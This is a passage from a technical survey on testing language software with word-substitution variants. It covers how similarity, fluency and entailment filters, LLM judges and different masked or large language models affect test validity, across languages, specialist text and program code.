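A similarity filter takes the cosine between two sentence vectors, which come from a model called a sentence encoder. A simplified encoder shows why one changed word has so little effect. Suppose that the sentence vector is the average of $n$ word vectors, all of the same length and at right angles to each other. If one word changes, and the old and new words have a cosine of $c$, the similarity of the two sentences is

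$$\cos(s, s') = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n}$$

Replacing one word with a completely unrelated one ($c = 0$) gives a similarity of 0.95 in a 20-word sentence and 0.80 in a five-word sentence. A fixed limit is therefore much stricter for short sentences than for long ones. The formula is only a rough guide, because in a real encoder each word affects the vectors of the others.

Measurements on real encoders show the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" and the same sentence with "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

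In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between sentence vectors, where a smaller angle means greater similarity. With the encoder SBERT, the average angle was 18° after a synonym replaced a word, 27° after an antonym did, and 43° for a full paraphrase. In all seven models they tested, the antonym version was closer to the original than the paraphrase was. They suggest that the models miss a single changed word because the two sentences share so many other words.

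The antonym gave a wider angle than the synonym in every model, so the score is of some use to a tester who only ever changes one word. But a limit loose enough to accept an ordinary paraphrase will also accept most antonyms.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) tested 29 encoders on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an altered version with a different meaning. When the alteration was an antonym, the encoders rated the altered version at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase was in 31% of cases. The figure was 29% for negation and 21% when the alteration swapped who did what to whom, as in "The tiger bites the snake" for "The snake bites the tiger".

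### Why "accept" and "reject" look alike

Comparing only the two words avoids the dilution, but words that mean different things can still have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues found that BERT's vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.846 for "accept" and "reject", and 0.978 for "Tom" and "Jack".

Part of the reason is that opposites appear in similar contexts. People accept and reject offers, applications and apologies, and a model that learns from context gives such words similar vectors. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes this as a well-known limitation that persists in recent encoders, and gives "hot" and "cold" as an example.

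The scale is also misleading, because unrelated words don't typically score zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the vectors in almost all layers of BERT and two other models point in roughly the same direction. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early large language model, two words picked at random have an average similarity of almost 1. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced much of this to a few of the numbers that make up each vector. In one layer of one model, a single number out of 768 accounted for 88% of the average similarity.

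So 0.846 may not be especially high for BERT. Huang and colleagues don't give the score for two unrelated words, which a tester would need to interpret the 0.846. For the same reason, a limit of 0.9 that works well with one set of vectors may be far too loose for another.

### Scoring fluency

Pseudo-perplexity measures how well a sentence fits what a masked language model expects. The program masks each token in turn, records the probability of the original token, and combines the results:

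$$\text{PPPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with token $i$ masked. A lower pseudo-perplexity is better. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the pseudo-perplexity is 2.

The score should catch "100% indicted", but it can't detect a fluent change of meaning because it has no access to the seed sentence. It also tends to be higher for common phrases. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) joined common four-word phrases at random to make long strings of nonsense. When the phrases came from the 10 or 50 most common, a masked model scored the nonsense as more fluent than real text.

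Conversely, a correct sentence full of rare names can look unnatural. Chen and Besenk reduce this problem by measuring the change from the seed sentence, $\mathcal{L}(x') - \mathcal{L}(x)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logarithm of the perplexity. They use GPT-2, which reads from left to right, and reject a test if the difference is more than 0.3, a rise in perplexity of about 35%.

### AEON's two scores

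AEON, the filter that Huang and colleagues built, gives each test one score for meaning and another for fluency. The meaning score tackles dilution by looking closely at the words around each change:

1. Split both texts into tokens and find the positions where they differ.
2. Use a pretrained model such as BERT to compute a vector for every token in its context.
3. Around each change, take a window of five tokens, with the changed token in the middle, and compute the cosine similarity between the old and new windows.
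4. Compute the similarity of the two whole texts.
5. Combine the lowest window score, the average window score and the whole-text score:

$$\text{Sim} = 0.1 \times \text{lowest} + 0.2 \times \text{average} + 0.7 \times \text{whole text}$$

Suppose a test changes one word, and that word's window scores 0.50 while the whole text scores 0.97. With only one window, the lowest and average window scores are the same, so AEON's score is $0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.7 \times 0.97 = 0.83$. AEON requires at least 0.87 for sentiment tests, so it discards the test, although the whole-text score alone would have passed it.

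The window also helps when a word has several senses. In the iPhone question that BAE altered, "charged" and "indicted" look similar on their own because both can mean "accused". The windows contain "100% charged" and "100% indicted", and only the first makes sense. Very short windows worked badly because the tokeniser may split a word into pieces, and long windows brought back the dilution.

The fluency score doesn't use the seed sentence. AEON masks each token of the follow-up in turn and records the probability that BERT gives to the original token. It then combines the lowest and average probabilities:

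$$\text{Nat} = 0.6 \times \text{lowest} + 0.4 \times \text{average}$$

The minimum score to pass is 0.21. If one token has a probability close to zero, the text can pass only if the average is at least 0.525. The threshold catches a single absurd word in an otherwise ordinary sentence, but it also penalises a correct sentence with one surprising word.

PSO changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece". AEON discarded this test because its meaning score was only 0.58, although its fluency score of 0.22 was just enough to pass.

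### How well AEON agrees with people

Huang and colleagues compared the meaning score with their human ratings, using several existing scores as baselines. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over their five datasets. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good test above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | What it compares | Average AUC |
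|---|---|---|
| AEON | windows and whole text | 0.75 |
| SimCSE | whole-sentence vectors | 0.69 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | the most active neurons in the system under test | 0.67 |
| SBERT | whole-sentence vectors | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | vectors of matching words | 0.58 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.52 |

BLEU performs close to chance because the two texts share nearly all their words. AEON had the highest AUC on four of the five datasets, but on pairs of questions it scored 0.63 and neuron coverage scored 0.76.

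The fluency score did worse, with an average AUC of 0.63. The only baselines were measures of neuron activity, which performed close to chance, so the comparison doesn't show whether AEON improves on ordinary perplexity. A newer language model isn't automatically a better filter. When Huang and colleagues tried RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later relatives of BERT, as the fluency scorer, BERT still agreed best with human judgements on average, though they don't report the margin.

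When AEON filtered the reported faults, the share of false alarms fell from 44.0% to 26.2%. Average ratings out of 5 rose from 2.6 to 3.4 for sameness of meaning and from 2.9 to 3.3 for naturalness. Huang and colleagues don't say how many tests AEON discarded. If the 500 rated reports included 280 real faults and AEON kept them all, about 379 reports would remain, so it must have discarded at least 120. It may have discarded many more, including real faults. The researchers also seem to have chosen AEON's limits using the same ratings, so the improvement could be smaller on new tests.

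### Checking whether each sentence implies the other

Instead of measuring similarity, a filter can check whether each sentence follows from the other. "The small room was clean" implies "The room was clean", but the reverse isn't true, so the two don't mean the same thing. Chen and Besenk use a model trained to recognise such implications and take the lower of its two probabilities:

$$M(x, x') = \min\big(P(\text{entails} \mid x, x'),\ P(\text{entails} \mid x', x)\big)$$

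They keep a test if $M$ is above 0.08. That is a very low bar, and they set it by looking at how many failures survived at each level rather than by consulting people. They then asked crowd workers whether each test kept its label and whether it was fluent. (Two column headings in their table of results seem to be swapped. The counts here use the reading that matches the percentages they report.)

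The filter passed 189 tests, and people agreed that 179 of them (94.7%) kept the label. It rejected 108, but 66 of those had also kept the label. It therefore caught 42 of the 52 bad tests but also rejected 27% of the good ones. Filtering raised the share of tests that kept their label only from 82% to 94.7%.

The perplexity filter was much weaker. It caught only 29 of the 95 tests that people found unnatural, and raised the share of fluent tests from 70% to 76%.

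The rule must be reversed for metamorphic relations that need a change of meaning. *Sentence Smith* kept only altered sentences that an entailment model classified as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators each checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98–100%. Detecting a clear contradiction seems easier than confirming that the meaning is unchanged, although the 90% threshold will also have removed many usable tests.

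### Stricter filters also discard real faults

Suppose a tool reports 100 faults, of which 60 are real. The illustrative figures in this table show what might happen as the tester raises the minimum similarity.

| Minimum similarity | Real faults kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 2 | 86% |

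Raising the limit from 0.90 to 0.95 saves the tester from reading seven false alarms but misses 24 real faults. This is worth doing only if the tester has plenty of seed sentences, as with news text but not with a small set of labelled medical notes.

Strict filters can greatly reduce the number of tests. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 successful attacks from 9,595 film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and their version produced 825. Many of the missing 6,557 were surely bad tests, but nobody knows how many good ones were lost.

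Running more tests only partly makes up for the faults a filter discards, because the filter discards some kinds of fault more than others. A limit on sentence similarity mostly removes tests with short sentences, and a limit on fluency removes tests with rare words. If a classifier fails mainly on short reviews or unusual vocabulary, a strict filter can hide the weakness however many tests the tester runs. A tester can check for this by reading a sample of the discarded tests.

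### When the filter shares the generator's mistakes

A filter is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the generator, but when both use masked language models, they can make exactly the same prediction. In the hotel example, the generator proposed "small" for the masked last word with an illustrative probability of 0.04. To score the fluency of "the room was small", a filter masks "small" again, which recreates the generator's input. If both use the same version of BERT, the probability is again 0.04. The filter gets new information only from the other positions, such as how well "room" fits in a sentence that ends with "small".

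Language models also tend to give better scores to text from related models. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium each gave the best scores to text from a generator built on the same version, while an outside model scored text from the largest generator best. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found the same bias in scores for summaries. These studies compared long passages rather than single replaced words, so they don't show how many bad substitutions a filter would pass if it were related to the model that proposed them.

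Chen and Besenk say their method risks this kind of correlated bias, but their results show no clear sign of it. They used a large language model to generate some tests and simple rules to generate others, then filtered all of them with two smaller models from different families. The table compares the share of tests that passed both filters with the share that people found both fluent and faithful to the label.

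| How the test was made | Passed the filters | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model removes or weakens a word | 81% | 74% |
| Language model inserts a word | 37% | 41% |
| Rule deletes a word | 38% | 19% |
| Rule inserts a word at the start | 48% | 24% |
| Rule inserts a word at random | 31% | 9% |

The filters were far too lenient with the crude edits and about right for the language model's. If they had favoured text from a language model, they should have been more lenient with the language model's edits than with the crude ones. This is some reassurance for testers who use different models to make and check the edits, but it is little evidence about using BERT to check BERT's edits.

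A filter can also make the same mistakes as the system under test. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a harmless rewording of a positive review as negative. A filter that is itself a classifier trained on the same reviews may make the same error and discard the test because the label appears to have changed. The tester then misses a real fault, and the discarded test looks like any other invalid one.

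### Large language models as judges

A tester can ask a large language model whether two sentences mean the same thing, or what label a sentence should have. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models agree with people about labels. Five models edited news stories, film reviews and pairs of sentences to try to change the correct label. Fifteen judge models and 90 people then labelled samples of the edited texts.

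Even the best choice of judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of labels it marked as changed. The direction of the error depended on the task. When the model Qwen2.5-7B judged its own edits, it marked 86% of the film reviews as changed, compared with 62% for people. For the sentence pairs, it marked 56% as changed, compared with 100% for people. As a filter for tests that expect the same label, this judge would discard too many film reviews and keep too many sentence pairs.

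Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge should come from a different model family and have no extra training on the dataset. Such judges most often came closest to human judgement. But averaging all the published gaps between judges and people gives about 28 points for models that judged their own edits and 29 for independent models without extra training, so independence alone brought no clear gain. The average was about 33 for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same datasets, though they were generally the most accurate on the original texts. Their larger gap fits the concern that a judge may share mistakes with the system under test.

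In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded questions to test whether chatbots would still answer faithfully from a supplied document. They used a large language model to judge whether the original and reworded questions meant the same thing, by checking that each implied the other. Some attacks generated thousands of candidates, which made it impractical to judge every one, so these attacks searched with a limit on sentence similarity and used the judge only for the final check.

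A judge can be less reliable inside a search than on ordinary questions. In one of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues adapted, a language model repeatedly rewrites the question and is heavily penalised whenever the judge marks the meaning as changed. The search therefore favours any rewording that the judge passes, including those it passes by mistake. A tester who uses a judge this way needs people to check a sample of the questions the search finally selects, because the judge's agreement with people on other questions may overstate its reliability on these.

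## Comparisons between language models, languages and subject areas

The human ratings of BAE and TextFooler don't show how much a better language model would help, because the two methods also use different filters. To measure that, a study has to change only the generator. Several studies have done part of this, mostly in English.

### Ten masked models in one procedure

For MERGE, their test of inference between sentences, Zgreabăn and colleagues used a smaller and a larger model from each of five masked model families (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and BART). They took 200 candidates from each model for each position. The seed pairs came from the public collections SNLI, which is based on photo captions, and MNLI, which covers many kinds of text.

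The same filters applied to all ten models, including the rule that a candidate must be at least as probable as the original word. In effect, this rule keeps the candidates that rank above the original word. If the original word is 17th on a model's list, the 16 candidates above it survive, which is 8% of the 200. The survival rate was usually 10–30%, but it was as low as 5% for some verbs and as high as 34% for some nouns and adjectives.

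The rule removes words that a model scores as less likely than the original, so it lets through fewer words from models that are better at predicting the original. The larger versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa had lower survival rates than the smaller versions for every class of word in every dataset. On MNLI, the smaller ALBERT model was the only source of 10% of the final variants, and the larger RoBERTa model was the only source of about 1%.

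Two of MERGE's designers gave 300 SNLI variants two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency and one for whether the correct answer still held. They counted a variant as good if the two scores added up to at least 9. BART had contributed more than the other models to the bad variants, so they dropped it and lost 318 seed pairs as a result. They had already rejected DeBERTa because its words were too often implausible.

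BART also proposed more words of the wrong class. When the original word was an adjective, only 34–38% of its candidates were adjectives, compared with 49–56% for the other models. This may be because BART's training often replaces several words with a single mask, so its training includes fewer examples of filling a gap with exactly one word.

After BART was dropped, one of the designers rated 100 finished variants from each dataset. MNLI counts as two datasets because half of its test material comes from kinds of text that its training material lacks. The designer rated 100% and 98% of the variants good for the two halves of MNLI, and 91% for SNLI. The rest were implausible, but all the variants were grammatical and kept their correct answers.

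The standard was fairly lenient about plausibility. One example in the rating guidelines changes "laughing" to "driving", and the result, "A man driving while at a restaurant", counts as good because it gets 4 for fluency and 5 for reasoning. That is reasonable for a test of logic, but a tester who wants sentences that people might write would probably reject it. Zgreabăn and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3 to check the 800 MNLI variants that only one person had rated. It flagged 18, and they agreed with one of those flags.

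### Why the source model hardly affected the scores

The systems under test did about as well on individual variants as on the seed pairs. MERGE's stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if a system gets a set share of its variants right. On this measure, most systems fell below their original accuracy once the required share passed about 50%.

Zgreabăn and colleagues then checked whether the source of the variants affected these scores. A system built on BERT might do better on BERT's words, which would make the test unfair. They used only the seed pairs for which BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT had all supplied variants, which left 150 pairs from SNLI and 954 from MNLI. Scores were consistently high on variants from the model the system was built on, but there was no other consistent pattern. Variants from a different-sized model in the same family gave the highest scores on only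 two of the three datasets.

One likely reason is that at least two models generated the same replacement for about 78% of the variants in the full set, so swapping one model for another would often have produced the same test.

The filters had a clearer effect. Zgreabăn and colleagues rebuilt the SNLI variants with some of the filters switched off. On average, the systems scored highest with all the filters on, followed by only the probability filter, only the word-class filter, and neither. They didn't have people rate these looser sets, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from invalid tests and how much from valid tests that were harder.

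Filtering can also shrink a large difference between generators. Let $v$ be the share of candidates that make valid tests, $s$ the share of valid tests that the filter keeps, and $t$ the share of invalid tests that it keeps. The valid share after filtering, $v'$, follows from

$$\frac{v'}{1-v'} = \frac{v}{1-v} \times \frac{s}{t}$$

The illustrative figures below compare two generators that each propose 200 candidate tests. The filter keeps half of the valid tests and 5% of the invalid ones. The system under test fails 2% of valid tests and 40% of invalid ones.

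| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid before filtering | 40% | 70% |
| Tests left after filtering | 46 | 73 |
| Valid after filtering | 87% | 96% |
| Tests that the system passes | 93% | 96% |
| Precision of the reported faults | 25% | 54% |

The generators differ by 30 percentage points in validity, but the system's scores differ by only three points. A person who reads the failure reports would find three false alarms for every real fault with generator A, and fewer than one with generator B. A researcher who compares average scores could easily miss this difference. MERGE's result is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants to rank systems by their scores, but it doesn't show that a tester who reads each reported fault can use any generator.

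### CLARE with three generators

Li and colleagues, who designed CLARE, ran it on 1,000 news stories with three masked models and left the rest of the program unchanged. One of the three was a distilled version of RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one.

| Generator | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled RoBERTa | 82 million | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
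| RoBERTa | 125 million | 79.3% | 6.3% | 88.9 | 0.75 |
| BERT | 110 million | 78.4% | 8.3% | 95.2 | 0.71 |

The smallest model did as well as the largest and ran twice as fast. BERT fooled the classifier about as often but had to change more words, and its sentences were less fluent and less similar to the originals. Each extra change tends to reduce both fluency and similarity, so the table doesn't show that BERT's individual replacements were worse than RoBERTa's.

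Li and colleagues suspect that BERT was at a disadvantage because the classifier was also built on BERT. MERGE's results weakly support this, since its systems did consistently well on words from their own underlying model. Using the same probability limit for all three models may also have contributed. RoBERTa spreads its probability over about 50,000 vocabulary entries and BERT over about 30,000, so the same limit may let through different numbers of candidates.

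All of these scores were computed automatically. The human raters in the CLARE study compared CLARE with TextFooler and did not compare the three generators. The table is therefore good evidence that model size has little effect on how often the search succeeds, but poor evidence of how many successes are valid.

### Better prediction and better meaning

Researchers who work on writing aids have compared many more models on lexical substitution, a task in which a program suggests replacements for a marked word in a sentence. Testers need nearly the same thing when the follow-up sentence must keep the original meaning.

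*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) was the largest English benchmark of this kind at the time. It has 1,132 marked words, each in a short passage, with possible substitutes from a thesaurus and from people. For each substitute that seemed at all promising, ten people said whether they would consider using it if they had written the sentence. A substitute counts as acceptable if more than half said yes. On average, a word has about four acceptable substitutes.

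This standard is demanding even for people. Annotators in an earlier project had suggested substitutes for the same words from memory, and the Swords raters did not find 75.7% of them acceptable. Four annotators had suggested "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but none of the Swords raters would have used it.

The benchmark scores a program's top ten suggestions by combining precision and recall. If a word has four acceptable substitutes and the list contains $x$ of them, the score is

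$$F = \frac{2 \times \frac{x}{10} \times \frac{x}{4}}{\frac{x}{10} + \frac{x}{4}} = \frac{x}{7}$$

A list with one acceptable word scores about 14%, and a list with all four scores 57%.

Two of the methods in the table below ask BERT to predict a word, with the original either masked or visible. Wada, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings*, instead compare the model's vectors for different words. For each of 30,000 common words, they average the vectors over sentences that contain the word, with separate averages for different uses. They then find the words whose averages are closest to the vector of the original word in its sentence. The last column gives the score after a further step, which puts the top candidates into the sentence and reorders them by how little the vector at that position changes.

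| Model | Method | Score | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | predict the masked word | 10.7% | 16.2% |
| BERT | predict with the word visible | 15.7% | 19.2% |
| BERT | compare vectors | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| XLNet | compare vectors | | 23.3% |
| BART | compare vectors | | 23.5% |
| DeBERTa-V3 | compare vectors | | 24.5% |
| GPT-3 | write substitutes from a prompt | 22.7% | 22.3% |

In this comparison, changing the method raises the score more than changing the model. With BERT as the model throughout, the change in method raises the score from 10.7% to 21.1%, or from less than one acceptable word in the top ten to about one and a half. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-V3, the best model that Wada and colleagues tried, adds only another 3.4 points. GPT-3 had an advantage because its prompt included worked examples from the benchmark's development data.

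These scores count any word missing from the benchmark as wrong, which is sometimes unfair. For example, GPT-3 generated "precinct" as a substitute for "zone" in a sentence about a free-trade zone, a good answer that the benchmark doesn't list. Lee and colleagues also give scores that ignore unlisted words, and the gaps nearly disappear. BERT with the word masked scores 30.9%, and GPT-3 scores 34.6%. But ignoring unlisted words also hides many of a masked model's worst substitutes, because a word with an unrelated meaning is unlikely to be in a thesaurus entry, so the stricter score is probably the better guide for a tester.

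BART and DeBERTa did well on this benchmark, but Zgreabăn and colleagues rejected both as generators. These results are compatible because a model can represent meaning well enough to do well at comparing vectors and still be poor at filling a gap. DeBERTa-V3, for example, learned to spot which words in a passage had been swapped, so it had no direct training in proposing words.

Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, studied how to combine the two abilities. In their example, "My daughter purchased a new car", both "automobile" and "bike" fit the gap, and only "automobile" keeps the meaning. One of their methods scores a substitute $s$ for an original word $T$ in context $C$ as

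$$P(s \mid C, T) \propto \frac{P(s \mid C)\, P(s \mid T)}{P(s)^{\beta}}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the language model's usual prediction from the context. The second is higher for words whose vectors are close to that of the original word. Dividing by the word's overall frequency, $P(s)$, stops very common words from being chosen too often, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that correction.

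A better language model improves the first factor directly. The second factor should separate "automobile" from "bike", but it relies on similarity scores, which often rate opposites as close. It also needs careful tuning because the first factor gives nearly all the probability to a few words. Arefyev and colleagues had to sharpen the second factor until it had a comparable effect. On one benchmark, their best system's first suggestion matched a human one in 49.5% of cases with this adjustment and 34.8% without it.

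Later work also favours models trained to preserve meaning. *ProLex* (2024) reports that a system built on a paraphrasing model performs best on Swords and two older benchmarks. In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024), substitutes from Llama 2, a large language model, worked better than those from BERT for detecting words whose meaning had changed over time. But BERT had to fill in a masked word, while Llama 2 was given the original word, so Llama 2's advantage may come from the newer model, the extra information, or both.

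Many tests would accept "bike" for "car", so the benchmark scores are most relevant to those that need a true paraphrase.

### Program code

Comparisons are cleaner for program code, because a compiler can automatically check part of a test's validity. In mutation testing, a tool plants small bugs in a program to see whether the program's own tests catch them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared such tools on 851 real Java bugs. They counted a real bug as detected if the tests that caught a planted bug also failed on the real one. With large language models, 76% of the real bugs were detected, compared with 42–44% for tools that follow fixed rules, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses. But only 67.2% of the models' planted bugs compiled, compared with 99.9% for the rules. Results varied widely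 among seven models given the same prompt, from StarChat-β, with 16.4% of planted bugs compiling and 38.5% of real bugs detected, to DeepSeek-V3, with 77.6% and 91.1%. For the four models with the highest detection rates, 75–78% of planted bugs compiled, so the gains in validity seem to level off. The compiler also misses changes that have no effect on what the program does. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found such changes in 10.6% of StarChat-β's compiling output and in 3–6% of the other models'.

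In code testing, the compiler automatically discards the worst third of the candidates. Testers of language software have no such filter, so a generator with the same error rate would do more harm there.

### Other languages

The tests of deployed translators provide little evidence about generators in languages other than English. SIT, TransRepair and PatInv altered English sentences and checked their translations into Chinese or Hindi. Testing translation from Chinese requires a generator that works in Chinese.

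Multilingual masked models can be much weaker than a model trained on one language. Wada and colleagues ran their method with mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. On the English Swords benchmark it scored 12.4%, compared with 21.1% for ordinary BERT. Both models chose from the same 30,000 words, so the number of candidates can't explain the gap. BERT's training text also included books, which may account for some of it.

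mBERT's vocabulary is a further handicap when a tester uses the model to fill gaps. It has 119,547 entries, or about 1,150 per language if shared equally, while the English BERT has about 30,000. More words are therefore split into pieces, and mBERT can't propose these words for a single mask. In Chinese, mBERT treats each character as a separate token, but most words have more than one character. A tester who skips split words, as MERGE does, would skip most Chinese words.

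In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) studied how mBERT and XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, fill gaps in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian sentences. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each of about 300 sentences per language and counted how often each model restored the exact word. When they shuffled all the words in the sentence, accuracy fell to nearly zero in every language.

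They also replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book", and asked the models for the dictionary form of the hidden word. In Chinese this changed fewer than 1% of the words and had little effect. In Russian it changed 56% of the words, and accuracy dropped substantially, as it did in German and Spanish.

The results suggest that these models rely on word endings as well as word order, which should help them propose words with endings that fit. But Feldman and colleagues measured how often a model recovers the original word, and a replacement is a different word, so their figures don't give the share of invalid tests in any of the five languages. At most, they suggest which languages need extra checks. A part-of-speech filter that accepts any noun in place of any other may be adequate in English, where most nouns have only two forms. In Russian, the filter should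 also check that the new noun has the right case and number.

Turkish was harder still. Its words can carry long strings of suffixes, so the models' vocabularies split many words into several pieces. Fewer than 250 Turkish sentences met the study's conditions, and accuracy was so low that Feldman and colleagues left Turkish out of their main comparison.

Agreement between words can also bias the choice of tests without making any of them invalid. Wada and colleagues point out that when a language model replaces "increase" in a phrase such as "with an increase in", it favours words that begin with a vowel sound, to fit "an". It therefore misses "hike" and "boost", which would be good replacements if the tester also changed "an" to "a". They expect the problem to be worse in languages with grammatical gender. After the Italian feminine article "una", for instance, a model will favour feminine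 nouns. A tester who changes one word at a time will therefore almost never replace a feminine noun with a masculine one, and will miss any fault that such a change would expose.

### Specialist text

MERGE gives a rough idea of how much the kind of text matters within English. It used the same generators and filters for SNLI and MNLI, yet 91% of the SNLI variants were good, compared with 98–100% of the MNLI variants. With only 100 variants from each dataset, chance could explain much of the gap.

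The probability rule was also stricter on SNLI, where 8–20% of noun candidates survived, compared with 16–34% on MNLI. The models were evidently better at predicting the original nouns in SNLI's photo captions, but the resulting variants were no better, and possibly slightly worse. Text that a model predicts well therefore doesn't necessarily give good tests.

Medical and legal text is likely to be more difficult because it contains many rare drug names and technical terms. Wada and colleagues note that language models give very low probabilities to rare words, especially words that the vocabulary splits into pieces. A generator that uses a masked model will therefore tend to replace these terms with more common words, and it may never propose the rare terms that a specialist system most needs to handle.

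Fluent, plausible mistakes are also more serious in medical and legal text. In a contract, "the tenant shall repair the roof" and "the tenant may repair the roof" are equally ordinary sentences, but only the first creates a duty. In a prescription, replacing one antibiotic with another may produce a natural sentence that is wrong for the patient. Ordinary raters can't be relied on to notice such mistakes, so a study of medical or legal tests would need doctors or lawyers to judge them. These are predictions about where invalid tests will occur, and they give no estimate of how common such tests are.

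### What a decisive experiment would look like

None of these comparisons settles how much the generator matters. Wada and colleagues held the method fixed across many models but didn't test any software with the results. Li and colleagues tested a classifier but used only automatic scores. Zgreabăn and colleagues had people rate the variants, but most variants came from several models at once. An experiment that settled the question would hold the method fixed across many models, test software with the variants, and have people rate them.

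A comparison of language models would use the same seed sentences, word positions, number of candidates per position, filters, metamorphic relation and output comparison, and change only the generator. A fixed number of candidates is fairer than a probability limit, because the same limit can be strict for one model and loose for another. Each generator should run once with the original word masked and once with it visible, since the Swords results suggest that masking may matter more than the choice of model. The comparison could include a large language model if its prompt limited it to changing the same word.

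People who don't know which model produced each sentence would then judge whether each test is valid. They should see random samples of all the tests, from before and after filtering, not just the tests that flagged a possible error. They should also see some unaltered sentences, to measure how often they reject ordinary text.

The number of sentences needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If two generators have valid shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tests to rate from each is roughly

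$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Researchers would need about 430 tests from each generator, each made from a different seed sentence, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% at the usual 5% significance level. With four generators and three raters per test, that comes to about 5,200 ratings for one setting. Huang and colleagues collected 1,500 for AEON, so the experiment would be large but not unreasonable.

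For each test that raises an alarm, the researchers would record whether the fault is real. This would give each generator's precision and the number of different real faults it exposes. Precision depends on how often the system under test fails, so they would need at least one weak system and one strong one. They should also repeat the experiment with a second filter and a second way of comparing outputs. If changing either one affects precision more than changing the generator does, a tester should improve that part first.

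The most useful result would be how much the generators differ after filtering. If a newer model produces more valid candidates but the filtered tests have the same precision, its main benefit is that the filter has less to discard, and a cheap model with a longer candidate list could do the same job. If precision stays low even when nearly all the tests are valid, the tester needs a better way to compare the outputs.

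## Large language models as generators

A tester can give a large language model the whole sentence, including the word to be replaced, with an instruction such as "Replace 'terrible' with a word that means the same, and change nothing else". Masking that word would turn "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible" into the same input. With the words left in, the two prompts differ, so the model can propose "marvellous" for the first review and "dreadful" for the second.

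The tester can also state the metamorphic relation in the prompt, so the same model can supply a synonym for a sentiment test and an antonym for a test like PatInv's, which expects the translations to differ. A masked model gives the same list for both tests, and the tester has to sort it afterwards. A prompt can also set conditions that no dictionary covers, such as "the tenant must still have the same duty".

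Using a large language model should also solve two smaller problems with masked models. It can write a word with any number of tokens, so it can propose a rare drug name that doesn't fit in a single mask. It can also change the article along with the noun, turning "an increase" into "a boost", whereas a masked model has to find a word that goes with "an".

### New ways to spoil a test

A masked model fills only the gap, but a prompted model rewrites the whole sentence and can change any part of it. The invented outputs in this table show what a prompted model might return if a tester asks for a synonym of "clean" in the hotel review.

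| Output | Problem |
|---|---|
| The staff were friendly and the room was spotless. | none |
| The staff were welcoming and the room was spotless. | a second change |
| The staff were friendly and the room was clean. | no change, so the test checks nothing |
| Here is the new sentence: The staff were friendly and the room was spotless. | words that don't belong to the review |
| I'm glad you enjoyed your stay! | a reply instead of a rewrite |

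A second change may be harmless in a sentiment test, though it makes the word that caused a failure harder to identify. It would be a bigger problem in TransRepair, which ignores only one stretch of difference between two translations and would probably report a second as an inconsistency.

Refusals matter most when testing software that detects abuse, because the seed sentences are abusive. If the generator refuses to rewrite one and the testing program uses the refusal as the follow-up sentence, the classifier will correctly label the refusal as harmless, and the test will wrongly report a fault.

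A few lines of code can catch most of these problems by comparing the two sentences word by word and keeping the test only if one word differs. But this check doesn't show whether the new word is a synonym.

The output of a large language model also varies between runs, because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probability. This gives the tester more variety. But a tester comparing two versions of a system should save the follow-up sentences and reuse them, because otherwise a change in the failure rate might come from the generator.

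### METAL

In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) tested Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They made the altered inputs with ordinary code and with the same three models. For synonyms, they prompted the model to "randomly replace a maximum of three synonyms for each sentence", which left the choice of words to the model.

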